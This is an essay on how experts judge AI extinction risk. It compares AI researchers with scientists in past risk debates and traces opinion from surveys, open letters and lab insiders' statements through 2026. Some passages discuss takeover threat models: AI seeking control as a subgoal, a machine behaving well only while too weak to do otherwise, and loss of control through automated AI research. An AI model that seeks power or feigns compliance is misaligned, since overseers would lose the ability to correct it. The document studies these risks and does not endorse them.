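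Research on nuclear waste comes closer to the comparison in the AI claim, which is between practitioners and scientists in other fields. In *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes* (1990), Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues surveyed several groups in Colorado and New Mexico, two states with large federal nuclear facilities. They wrote to 1,513 members of a national scientific society who worked in physics, biology, geology, chemistry, medicine or engineering, and 1,011 replied, a much higher response rate than in the surveys of AI researchers. Sandia National Laboratories, a federal nuclear weapons laboratory, funded the work.

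| Saw "extreme" or "a lot of" risk | Transporting waste | Storing it permanently |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 28% | 25% |
| Business association members | 37% | 35% |
| General public | 65% | 56% |
| Sierra Club members | 71% | 69% |

*Politics and scientific expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993) then compared what appear to be the same 1,011 scientists with one another. Life scientists saw more risk from nuclear energy and waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Whatever their field, scientists at universities or in state and local government saw more risk than those who worked for federal organizations, for private laboratories or as business consultants. The differences were statistically significant, but in a sample this large they could still be small.

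Nuclear waste is the best parallel to the supposed pattern in AI, because the scientists whose training was closest to nuclear technology worried less than life scientists did. But the life scientists also had relevant expertise. Biologists know less than physicists about how waste gives off radiation, but more about what radiation does to living cells.

Specialized knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because a discipline brings together people with similar values as well as similar training. The life scientists also saw more environmental risk in general and objected more strongly to imposing risks on people who had not consented. *Risk Perceptions of Men and Women Scientists* adds that women scientists in these two states saw substantially more nuclear risk than men did, and that gender and field each made a separate difference.

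### Climate specialists

In climate science, specialists were more convinced of the problem than scientists in neighboring fields. In a survey published in 2009, Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman asked 10,257 earth scientists, mostly at universities and government institutions, whether human activity was a significant contributor to changing global temperatures. Of the 3,146 who responded, 82% said yes. Among climate scientists who published mainly on climate change, 75 of 77 (97%) said yes.

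Agreement was lowest, at 47%, among economic geologists, who study deposits of minerals and fuels. Monash Lens' *The scientific consensus on climate change gets even stronger* (2021) notes that this group includes scientists who work for the fossil fuel industry. But the survey drew mostly on universities and government, so the economic geologists who took part in 2009 probably had a more indirect stake in the industry, through their students, research funding and professional circles.

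That stake didn't fix their opinion permanently. When researchers repeated the survey in 2019, agreement among economic geologists had risen to 84%, according to LSU's *How has scientific agreement on the anthropogenic nature of climate change evolved*. The geologists who answered in 2019 were not necessarily the same people as before, but their field still studied fuel deposits, and ten more years of evidence had accumulated. *Consensus revisited* (Myers, Doran and colleagues, 2021) found 98.7% agreement among 153 confirmed climate experts that the warming was mostly due to human activity.

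Climate scientists are experts on the harm but don't make the technology that causes it, so they are more like the biologists in the nuclear survey than the reactor engineers. Comparing them with machine learning practitioners therefore confuses closeness to the harm with closeness to the technology.

### The biologists who stopped their own experiments

Recombinant DNA is a clearer case of makers raising an alarm. The technique joins genetic material from different organisms. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, phoned him to object, and Berg postponed the experiment.

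In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or genes from tumor viruses. The signers included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the practical method for copying foreign genes in bacteria. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel on AI met in 2009. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the estimated danger, including sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them.

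The signers called for a pause even though no recombinant organism had hurt anyone and the pause would delay research their own careers depended on. But they had some selfish reasons for caution, since an accident would have endangered their own staff first and might have led to severe laws. The pause was also short and covered only part of their work.

The scientists doing these experiments were worried in 1974, but by 1979 the most worried people were probably outsiders. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily halted some of the experiments at Harvard and MIT. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the alarm as a mistake. At a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, specialists in infectious disease concluded that such work could not turn the laboratory strain of *E. coli* into an epidemic germ.

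### Rutherford and Szilard

On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany for London, read about the speech in The Times and was annoyed. By his own account, he was crossing a street soon afterward when he thought of a way to get power from atoms.

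Rutherford had good evidence. Physicists at the time split atoms by firing protons at them, but protons and nuclei are both positively charged and repel each other, so nearly all the protons missed and the process used more energy than it released. Szilard thought of neutrons, which have no charge. If a neutron split an atom and released two more neutrons, those could split two atoms, then four, then eight. After 80 doublings, the reaction would be splitting about as many atoms as there are in half a kilogram of uranium.

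Stuart Russell told this story in a 2014 essay for Edge, partly in answer to Rodney Brooks, who thought dangerous AI was centuries away. He used it to argue that an authority can declare something impossible only hours before someone works out how to do it. This is a strong reply to anyone who assumes future methods will have the same limits as present ones.

But the story doesn't show that outsiders predict better than insiders, because Szilard was also an insider by discipline. He had a doctorate in physics and had worked alongside Einstein in Berlin. Rutherford was much closer to the hands-on work, since he ran a leading nuclear laboratory and Szilard had no laboratory. Szilard's idea also needed years of further work. He did not know which element would work, chemists in Berlin discovered the splitting of uranium only in December 1938, and the first reactor ran in December 1942, nine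 years after the speech.

Rutherford reportedly advised a senior British defense official to keep an eye on the subject, so he may have been less certain than he sounded. People remember his remark because it turned out to be wrong. In 1989, two chemists announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. Most nuclear physicists were skeptical, and they were right.

In 1939 Szilard wanted physicists to keep their work on chain reactions secret. Enrico Fermi, who would build the first reactor, thought a chain reaction in uranium was only a remote possibility. Asked what he meant by "remote", he said perhaps 10%. According to Szilard, the physicist Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means we may die of it. Fermi and Rabi could accept the same number and still disagree about whether to worry, much as people did about the 5% in the AI Impacts survey.

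### Which features sort the cases

| Case | More concerned or convinced | Less so | Did the less concerned have more at stake? | Had harm occurred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | University and government toxicologists | Industry toxicologists | Yes | Yes, from some chemicals |
| Nuclear waste | Life scientists, university staff | Physicists and engineers, federal and private laboratory staff | Often | Some contamination |
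| Climate, 2009 | Climate specialists | Economic geologists | Indirectly | Yes |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Developers of the technique | Colleagues who opposed a pause | No | No |
| Chain reaction, 1933 | Szilard | Rutherford | No | No |

Across the surveys, a direct stake in the technology best predicts how worried experts were. Toxicologists in industry were less worried than other toxicologists, even though they share a discipline. Discipline also matters, as the nuclear survey shows even after allowing for employer, but its effect isn't always in the same direction. Experts on the harm were more worried than the technology's developers about nuclear waste, but less worried than the developers had been about recombinant DNA. Observed harm doesn't determine who raises the alarm first, but good evidence about harm can narrow a disagreement, as it did among earth scientists by 2019.

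Before 2022, AI resembled the toxicology case in some ways. Company researchers had a financial stake, and Severin Field's later survey gave weak evidence that they took catastrophic risks a little less seriously than academics did. But toxicologists had animal tests and records of poisonings, and no comparable evidence existed about AI takeover. In that respect AI was more like nuclear physics in 1933, when specialists were judging a machine that nobody knew how to build.

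The biologists of 1974 faced a more immediate decision than machine learning researchers did in 2016. Within months, Berg could have done the experiment that worried Pollack. Most machine learning researchers thought the machines people worried about were decades away, so they had no dangerous experiment to postpone.

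## How researchers' views moved after ChatGPT

On November 30, 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, whose command of language surprised even many longtime neural network researchers. Their reactions are a rough test of the competing explanations for their skepticism. If they had doubted AI takeover because they saw how limited existing systems were, better systems should have made them expect powerful AI sooner. If they had never examined the arguments, the publicity after the release should have led them to judge powerful AI more dangerous. If incentives had shaped their views, the growing investment in AI should have discouraged alarm. If the skepticism reflected who chose to work in the field, views should have changed little within a year, because most of the same people were still there.

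### Geoffrey Hinton

In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton met Nick Bostrom at the Royal Society in London and told him that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070". *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), published in The New Yorker, describes the conversation, and the blog post *Horikoshi among us today* (2015) reproduces part of it. Hinton put himself "in the camp that is hopeless", but his worry was that political systems would use AI to terrorize people. Asked whether anyone could control an AI, he said it was like asking whether a child can control its parents. He said that a baby can control its mother because of biology, but that less intelligent things otherwise had a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones.

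So Hinton already accepted much of the argument about control. What he lacked was a reason to think the problem was close.

Geoffrey Hinton announced in May 2023 that he had left Google. He told The New York Times that he had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he no longer thought so. Days later he guessed five to 20 years, without much confidence. He gave Wired two reasons for the change. PaLM, a Google language model, had explained a joke he made up, something he had said for years that AI would take a long time to do. He also now thought he had probably been wrong to assume that neural networks would have to become more like the brain to become much more capable.

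Hinton guessed that a large language model had about a trillion connections, compared with about 100 trillion in a brain, yet it held far more factual knowledge than any person. He concluded that the standard method of training neural networks might be better than the brain's way of learning. Digital systems can also share what they learn, while people have to explain things to one another sentence by sentence. If 1,000 copies of a model each study different data, a program can combine the changes to their connections so that every copy has what all 1,000 learned. Hinton also remarked, as MIT Sloan reported, that "we've got immortality, but it's not for us," because a stored model survives the loss of the computer it runs on.

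The point about copies is strong because it follows from how computers work. The comparison of connections is weaker because language models train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so knowing more facts doesn't show that they learn more from each example. Andrew Ng had made much the same point about translation programs in 2015.

Hinton explained the danger in terms of instrumental convergence. In *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, Rothman quotes him as saying that getting more control is a subgoal that "helps with almost all goals", and that nobody knows how to prevent AI from wanting it. Hinton had believed something close to this in 2015, so he mostly changed his mind about timing.

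Hinton said he left Google so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company, which he said had acted responsibly. *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2025) describes the public campaign that followed. His departure is evidence that a job can restrain what people say, but not that the job had shaped his beliefs, which changed while he was still at Google. Axios reports that he puts the chance of extinction at 10–20%. In August 2025 he suggested giving AI something like maternal instincts, the one exception he had named ten years earlier.

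### Yoshua Bengio

Yoshua Bengio says that he had resisted the argument emotionally, but also that the evidence changed. He told the US Senate in July 2023 that he had been surprised by the leap made by systems such as ChatGPT, which made it hard to tell whether one was talking to a person or a machine. He and other leading researchers now thought human-level AI might be a few years or decades away. That March, he had signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. The letter had more than 27,000 signatures by early May, according to MIT Sloan.

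Bengio put the chance that AI "turns out catastrophic" at 20% that year, in a remark that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes. Australia's ABC, which interviewed him, reported two of the figures behind his estimate: a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade, and a somewhat higher chance that AI, or people using it, would then act against humanity on a large scale. Multiplying 50% by 50% gives 25%, close to his answer. If he had still given human-level AI only a 5% chance within the decade, the same calculation would have given 2.5%. Someone who changes their mind only about timing can therefore sound ten times as worried. His figure also includes deliberate misuse by people, so it is not an estimate of AI takeover alone.

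ChatGPT was a good reason to abandon confident predictions of slow progress. It was much weaker evidence about whether a superhuman machine would resist control, because it was not superhuman overall and mostly did what people asked.

### Why LeCun and Ng did not move

Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for their work on neural networks. All three knew the technology and the argument for concern, but only LeCun remained unconvinced. Neither expertise nor unfamiliarity with the argument can explain why he disagreed with the other two.

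LeCun thought language models were the wrong route to human-level AI because they lacked a good model of the physical world and could not really plan. In 2024 he supported this with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimated that the optic nerves carry about 20 million bytes a second, for a total of roughly 10^15 bytes. That is about 50 times the roughly 2 × 10^13 bytes of text used to train a large language model. Counting bytes overstates the child's advantage, because much of what the eyes take in is repetitive, but the calculation does show how much of a child's experience text leaves out.

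Some of Yann LeCun's specific predictions failed. In early 2022 he said that no model trained only on text would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, but language models soon answered such questions correctly. Many researchers still shared his broader doubt. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 AAAI members in which 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI).

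In late 2024 LeCun said human-level AI was possible within about a decade if research on methods other than language models went well, but he still dismissed the danger. He expected engineers to build machines that could act only by satisfying objectives and safety limits people had set, which was essentially his reply to Stuart Russell in 2019. Language models gave him no reason to change this view, because he never thought they would become human-level AI.

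Ng's position depended more on how far away he thought AGI was, and he continued to say it was decades away. In June 2023 he and Hinton discussed catastrophic risk and published two points of agreement: that AI scientists should try to reach a consensus on the risks, as climate scientists had on climate change, and that AI models understand the world to some extent. They still disagreed about how dangerous AI was.

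In a small experiment later that year, Ng gave GPT-4 access to a pretend function for starting a nuclear war, told it to reduce carbon emissions, and reminded it that people cause most of them. However he worded the request, the model never called the function and instead chose measures such as a publicity campaign. This is fair evidence against the idea that a capable system will follow every instruction so literally that it causes disaster. It doesn't address Bostrom's worry about a machine that behaves well only while it is too weak to do otherwise. GPT-4 may also have avoided the function only because its developers had trained it to refuse violent requests.

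### The statement on extinction

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many experts and executives signed it.

After the May 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, critics could no longer credibly say that the warnings came only from people who had never built AI systems. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Shane Legg, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, and David Silver, who had led the work on AlphaGo. Eric Horvitz, who had set up the AAAI panel that found little reason to worry in 2009, also signed.

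The statement also committed its signers to more than the 2015 open letter, which did not use the word "extinction". It still gave no probability, date or policy. Someone who saw a 1% chance of extinction could sign it, just as someone can support preparing for pandemics without expecting one this year.

LeCun had signed the 2015 letter but refused to sign the statement. He replied that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks because it didn't exist, and that it was too early to discuss making it safe when nobody had a design for AI as capable as a dog. Ng objected that AI would help people deal with pandemics, climate change and asteroids, so anyone who wanted humanity to survive should want faster progress. He weighed one risk against others, a comparison missing from the statement, but he assumed that the risk from AI was small.

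### What thousands of researchers said in 2023

Signatures can't show how common a view is. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers what pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose a slower pace while 39% chose a faster one. Researchers may have become more cautious, but the two surveys asked different questions, and a researcher can favor a slowdown without expecting an AI takeover.

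The 2023 survey remains the standard source for estimates of the danger. Katja Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 AI Impacts still listed the new results as "coming soon". In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* still used the 2023 answers as its human benchmark. It reports that 241 language models gave a higher figure than the researchers had when asked the same question. Those models learned from text that people wrote, so their answers are not independent evidence.

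The 2023 survey ran from October 5 to 24, almost a year after ChatGPT's release. It had 2,778 respondents from six publication venues, compared with 738 from two in 2022. The 2023 respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, 13 years earlier than the 2022 forecast of 2060. Between 2016 and 2022, the date had moved by only one year.

These dates are sensitive to wording. Half the respondents estimated the probability of arrival by given years, and the other half estimated how many years it would take to reach given probabilities. A 50% chance was 34 years away for the first group and 17 for the second, a bigger gap than the 13-year shift. For machines that could do every occupation, instead of every task, the date was 2116. But the 2022 survey used the same wordings, and the occupation forecast also moved earlier, by 48 years. The direction of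 the change is therefore fairly clear, even though the dates are unreliable.

Researchers' opinions about the danger changed much less. All respondents received the question about long-run outcomes and one of three questions about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

| What the 2023 survey asked about | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming the machines will exist | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
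| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Human inability to control AI causes the same | 661 | 10% | 51% |

As in 2022, the median answer was higher for the question about control than for the broader question about AI advances. But the underlying difference, given in the last column, was small (51% against 47%) and could have been due to chance.

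### An earlier date but much the same danger

Respondents had to assume that the machines would exist when answering the question about long-run outcomes, so they could expect the machines earlier without changing their answers. The risk would still come sooner. If disaster would follow quickly after the machines arrived, a researcher who gives it a 5% chance sees a 2.5% risk by the date when there is a 50% chance that they have arrived. In the combined forecasts, that date moved from 2060 to 2047. A government or a parent could reasonably care about this even though the total risk stayed the same.

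These results fit the view that practitioners had learned more from their work about how far off advanced AI was than about how dangerous it would be. When the systems improved, researchers revised their forecasts of when it would arrive. The results fit less well with the idea that most researchers would become alarmed once they heard the arguments about risk, because newspapers carried those arguments throughout 2023 and the median risk estimate stayed at 5%. However, most respondents may not have studied the risk closely, since only 10.3% said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

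The average chance researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share who put it at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. The money flowing into AI could explain the drop, as the incentive explanation suggests, but so could a change in who answered the question. Only 559 of the 738 respondents answered it in 2022, compared with 2,704 of 2,778 in 2023. If the people who gave up partway in 2022 were less worried than those who continued, the 2022 average was too high. Support for giving safety research more priority rose and stayed higher, going from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023.

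Researchers remained most doubtful that AI would seek power, the step that takeover most depends on. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of 11 traits. "Take actions to attain power" was the only one whose median answer fell below an even chance. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of this group still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

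### Objections to the survey

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, several researchers said the survey leaned toward alarm. Tom Dietterich, a former AAAI president, declined to take part after reading the questions. He objected that respondents had to assume for some questions that machines would outperform people at every task, which not every AI researcher accepts. He also doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis.

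Dietterich's first objection applies to the question about long-run outcomes but not to the three about extinction, which made no such assumption and still had medians of 5% or 10%. AI Impacts also replies that half the respondents answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. Dietterich was right about the lack of careful analysis, which makes the survey poor evidence of what will happen, and Grace and colleagues themselves warn against treating the answers as a reliable guide to the truth. The survey is still good evidence of what researchers believed.

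Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part and complained that the survey's questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen or what the AI could do. This vagueness makes the answers hard to interpret, but it probably didn't inflate them, since the one question that named a cause, loss of control, had the highest median. AI Impacts concedes that respondents may have been thinking of severe disempowerment or other disasters rather than extinction. Headlines about a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity therefore went beyond the survey's questions.

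The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell challenged the popular claim that half of AI researchers in the 2022 wave saw at least a 10% chance of AI killing everyone. Sundin's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* also rejected the claim and pointed readers to her fact-check. The claim came from the question about control, which only 162 people had answered. AI Impacts replies that it chose at random who would get each question, so a small group still represents all the respondents. That is correct, though with 162 people the true share could easily be eight points higher or lower. Four times as many people answered in 2023, and the share was 51%, close to the 2022 result. However, the claim was inaccurate in describing the question as being about AI "killing everyone".

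A larger sample can still be unrepresentative. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the survey and suspected that junior researchers and people eager to be heard were more likely to respond. She also noted that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Seniority made little difference to estimates of an extremely bad outcome, so an excess of junior respondents would not have changed the results much. Including the ethics conferences might have lowered the estimates slightly, but those conferences are far smaller than the six venues in the survey.

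Response bias is the most serious problem, because 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted didn't take part. But its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", it paid respondents $50, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little about the subject gave the same 5% median as everyone else, so people already worried about AI can't account for that figure.

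This check doesn't cover skeptics who stayed away on principle, as Dietterich did. AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll in which about 10% of non-respondents had such reasons, or 8.5% of everyone contacted. Among respondents, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If those skeptics had all answered 0% and everyone else resembled the respondents, 53% of the whole group would still give at least 5%, and the median would not change. It would fall below 5% only if such skeptics made up about 14% of the people contacted, which is possible but more than the poll suggests.

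Some critics also pointed to the survey's funders, several of which support effective altruism or work on existential risk. Grace answers that such surveys are easy to fund, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went to paying respondents in order to reduce bias. Readers have to take her word on the first point, but the questions and anonymized data are public, so critics can check for slanted wording themselves.

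O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London rejected the practice of asking researchers for probabilities. They argue that it treats researchers as forecasters and hides how varied and uncertain their opinions are. In June and July 2024 they asked AI preprint authors, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% of the answers were about existential risk, compared with 11% about malicious use and 9% about misinformation. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* presents this as very different from the familiar story of alarmed computer scientists.

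The 3% slightly understates such worries, because the team counted alignment and control (4%), advanced AI (2%), unspecified safety fears (2%) and disempowerment (1%) separately. Even together, all five categories cover at most about 12% of the answers.

AI Impacts rightly criticizes the UCL survey for a response rate of 4%. The UCL team analyzed 4,260 responses from 99,516 invitations, and the 7.6% it reports counts everyone who started the survey. AI Impacts' own response rate, 15%, is considerably better.

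The two surveys don't really conflict, though, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still name misinformation as their main worry if they are nearly certain that AI will spread it. The AI Impacts respondents had similar priorities, since 86% of them thought that AI-generated false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. In the UCL survey, 51% agreed that AGI was inevitable and only 24% disagreed, so the team goes too far in concluding from the answers that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. Only 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not think it inevitable.

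## Which researchers are most concerned in 2025 and 2026

The large surveys of 2023 and 2024 grouped researchers by where they had published, so they did not separate people who used a frontier lab's unreleased models every day from people who had never seen one. Evidence about how such access relates to concern comes mostly from interviews, open letters and social media posts. It suggests that some of the people closest to the newest models are now among the most worried, but it is poor evidence of how many of their colleagues agree.

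### Lab staff and academics in 2025

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers about AI systems that help build the next generation of AI. Such systems might set off something like I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. The researchers included seven who worked at frontier labs, four who used to work at one, and nine academics, six of whom were doctoral students or postdoctoral fellows.

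Twenty of the 25 interviewees named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They must have included at least four of the nine academics, so this worry was not confined to the labs. In 18 interviews, people said automation would make other risks worse, because faster research would bring dangerous abilities sooner. In 17, they feared that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it.

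The groups disagreed more about whether progress would become explosive. Academics doubted this more than lab staff did, but again the division was not clean. Sixteen interviewees raised technical doubts about explosive growth, such as a shortage of computing power or data. Only 14 interviewees had never worked at a frontier lab, so at least two of the doubters had. One lab researcher expected gradual change and objected to the idea that somebody would one day try self-improvement and suddenly get it working.

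The figure of 20 out of 25 is weak evidence about AI researchers in general because of how Field and his colleagues found participants. Ten came through recommendations and professional contacts, including contacts from MATS, the training program for safety researchers, which also funded the study. Seven had written papers that turned up in searches for phrases such as "intelligence explosion". The other eight came from conference workshops on subjects such as self-improving models. The interviewers looked for critics and asked participants to suggest people who disagreed with them. But researchers who thought the whole subject was silly were probably more likely to be among the 157 invitees who did not take part.

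The interviewees' explanations for the split resemble the arguments in the old debate, with the roles reversed. In 2017 Rodney Brooks said that people who feared AI didn't know how hard it was to make anything work. In 2025 a lab researcher found it ironic that academics seemed "less clued in" than many politicians and members of the public. A former lab researcher said that people inside the labs had seen one objection after another turn out to be false as the models improved.

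Academics described a culture in which criticism earns respect. One doctoral student said anyone who brought up an intelligence explosion at a university risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Lab staff said their leaders encouraged such conversations. The more skeptical interviewees said labs answer to investors and so have reason to exaggerate what their systems will do. Some lab staff also said strong believers tend to leave universities for the labs, which is a selection effect rather than an effect of access.

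Geography may explain part of the gap. A professor from China said that people there mostly considered an intelligence explosion impossible or years away, and that Chinese companies focused on applications. Interviewees with experience of Germany and Britain described similar doubts. If people in Silicon Valley see the future differently from people elsewhere, then differences between its companies and the world's universities partly reflect location. But location can't be the whole explanation, because the study also included academics from Berkeley and Stanford.

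Most respondents to the 2025 AAAI survey doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, which fits the academics' side of this split. They may still have been concerned about risk. When asked to choose, 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23% prioritized pursuing AGI directly. They answered before AI solved famous open problems in mathematics in 2026, so some may have since changed their minds about scaling.

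### Pacing the Frontier

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that once AI automates AI research, its capabilities could rapidly advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

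The statement asks for a way to slow AI development, but does not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signers argue that industry and governments may need a way to gain time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The statement gives no probability and does not mention extinction. Someone could sign it because they feared an AI takeover or because they wanted more time to fix security holes.

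Seventy-six signers added comments, and their reasons differed widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Laura Weidinger of Google argued more modestly that if AI will change the world as much as electricity did, people should introduce it with some care.

The names at the top of the list include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, so it is hard to describe the signers as safety specialists whom their companies ignore. Two years earlier, the four signers of *A Right to Warn* who then worked at OpenAI had withheld their names.

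That change is better evidence of what staff could safely say in public than of what they believed, because signing a statement carries very little risk when the chief executive or chief scientist has signed it too. At some companies, refusing may even have felt awkward.

The number of signatures also means little without the number of people who could have signed. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) gave the total on July 28, and *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) gave a higher one the next day, but the statement does not give the number of eligible employees. Total headcounts would be misleading for Google and Meta, where most people work on other things. If 10,000 people were eligible, 1,171 signatures would be about 12% of them, and if 20,000 were, about 6%. Both eligibility figures are invented, but they show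 that a very large open letter can still come from a small minority. Those who did not sign may have disagreed, never seen the letter, or disliked the idea of involving the US government.

### Coxon's resignation and the estimates of 10%

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, where a language model learns from an enormous collection of text, so he was close to AI through both hands-on work and access. He wrote on X that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who sounded measured in the press expressed fear in private.

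According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, so he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation. This is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but weaker evidence about his colleagues, whose private conversations nobody else can check.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, was among those colleagues who supported him in public. He agreed that staff sincerely believed AI could kill everyone, and he put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* notes that the figure was his personal estimate and that he considered the risk from current models low. He was worried about superintelligence that might emerge once AI improves itself.

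Later that month, Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 10% or more, a level he called "ridiculously high". He said this in a series of video testimonials for the nonprofit Palisade Research, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

These numbers shocked the public, but they were not unusual among AI researchers. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 47% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, with no time limit. Nanda also set no time limit, but he spoke only of extinction.

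Hubinger's estimate was 10% within ten years, while the median respondent in 2023 gave a 5% chance of extinction or disempowerment within 100 years. Spread evenly, Hubinger's estimate is about 1% a year, twenty times the median respondent's 0.05%. Few people expect the risk to be spread evenly, and most of those respondents thought dangerous machines were decades away. But the comparison shows that Hubinger sees a much more urgent problem than the 10% figure alone suggests.

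Much of the difference between a lab employee and an academic could therefore still be about timing. Like Ruth and Omar, they could agree about how dangerous superintelligence would be but give very different estimates for the next decade. Field's interviews suggest this kind of disagreement, because lab staff mostly expected fewer obstacles to automated AI research than academics did.

Paul Christiano, who had worked on AI safety for at least a decade, formerly led alignment at OpenAI and joined its board that September. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Christiano now saw a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He also expected people to lose control permanently if they built superintelligence without better alignment methods.

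Some of those who were worried did not give a probability. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he did not know how likely literal extinction was, but that humanity would be lucky to avoid all the ways AI could go badly. According to Axios, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Two people who both say 10% may have put very different amounts of thought into the number, and may not mean the same outcome. Amodei's estimate of 25% was for things going "really, really badly", which could include disasters that people survive.

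### How far the insiders speak for their colleagues

Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

If this is true, people may become more worried as they learn more about the technology. It could also reflect who started the companies, since several of Anthropic's founders were worried from the start and still hold senior posts. An employee who joined last year for the salary is likely to be more junior and less worried, even if seniority has no effect on anyone's opinion. Marks was also giving his impression, and among the published researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, seniority made little difference to estimates of an extremely bad outcome.

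Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected warnings from nine people who worked or had worked at leading AI companies, all from the days around Coxon's resignation. One of them, Anna Wang, who had worked at Google DeepMind before joining Anthropic, said Coxon's view was common among her peers. The selection effect that made physicists look alarmed in 2014 also applies to such collections. A lab employee who thought Coxon was wrong had little to gain from disputing a post with more than 110 million views, and journalists were looking for people who agreed with him.

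Several of the best-known of these researchers, including Hubinger and Marks, worked in safety. People who already feared AI are more likely to apply for safety jobs, and thinking about disasters at work may make disasters seem more likely. Coxon's case is more telling because he had worked on making models more capable. Some of the scientists who signed the July statement had also done such work, though they endorsed a much milder claim.

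Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, thought the leaders' actions did not match their warnings. In September Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman quickly agreed. Both their companies released new models that month, although OpenAI said it had held back a more powerful one. Irving said that the companies exaggerated how much of the problem was coordination, and that anyone doing something very dangerous should simply slow down. An executive might answer that a company that slows down alone will lose its influence to a less careful one, a kind of argument that Yoshua Bengio had already called motivated reasoning.

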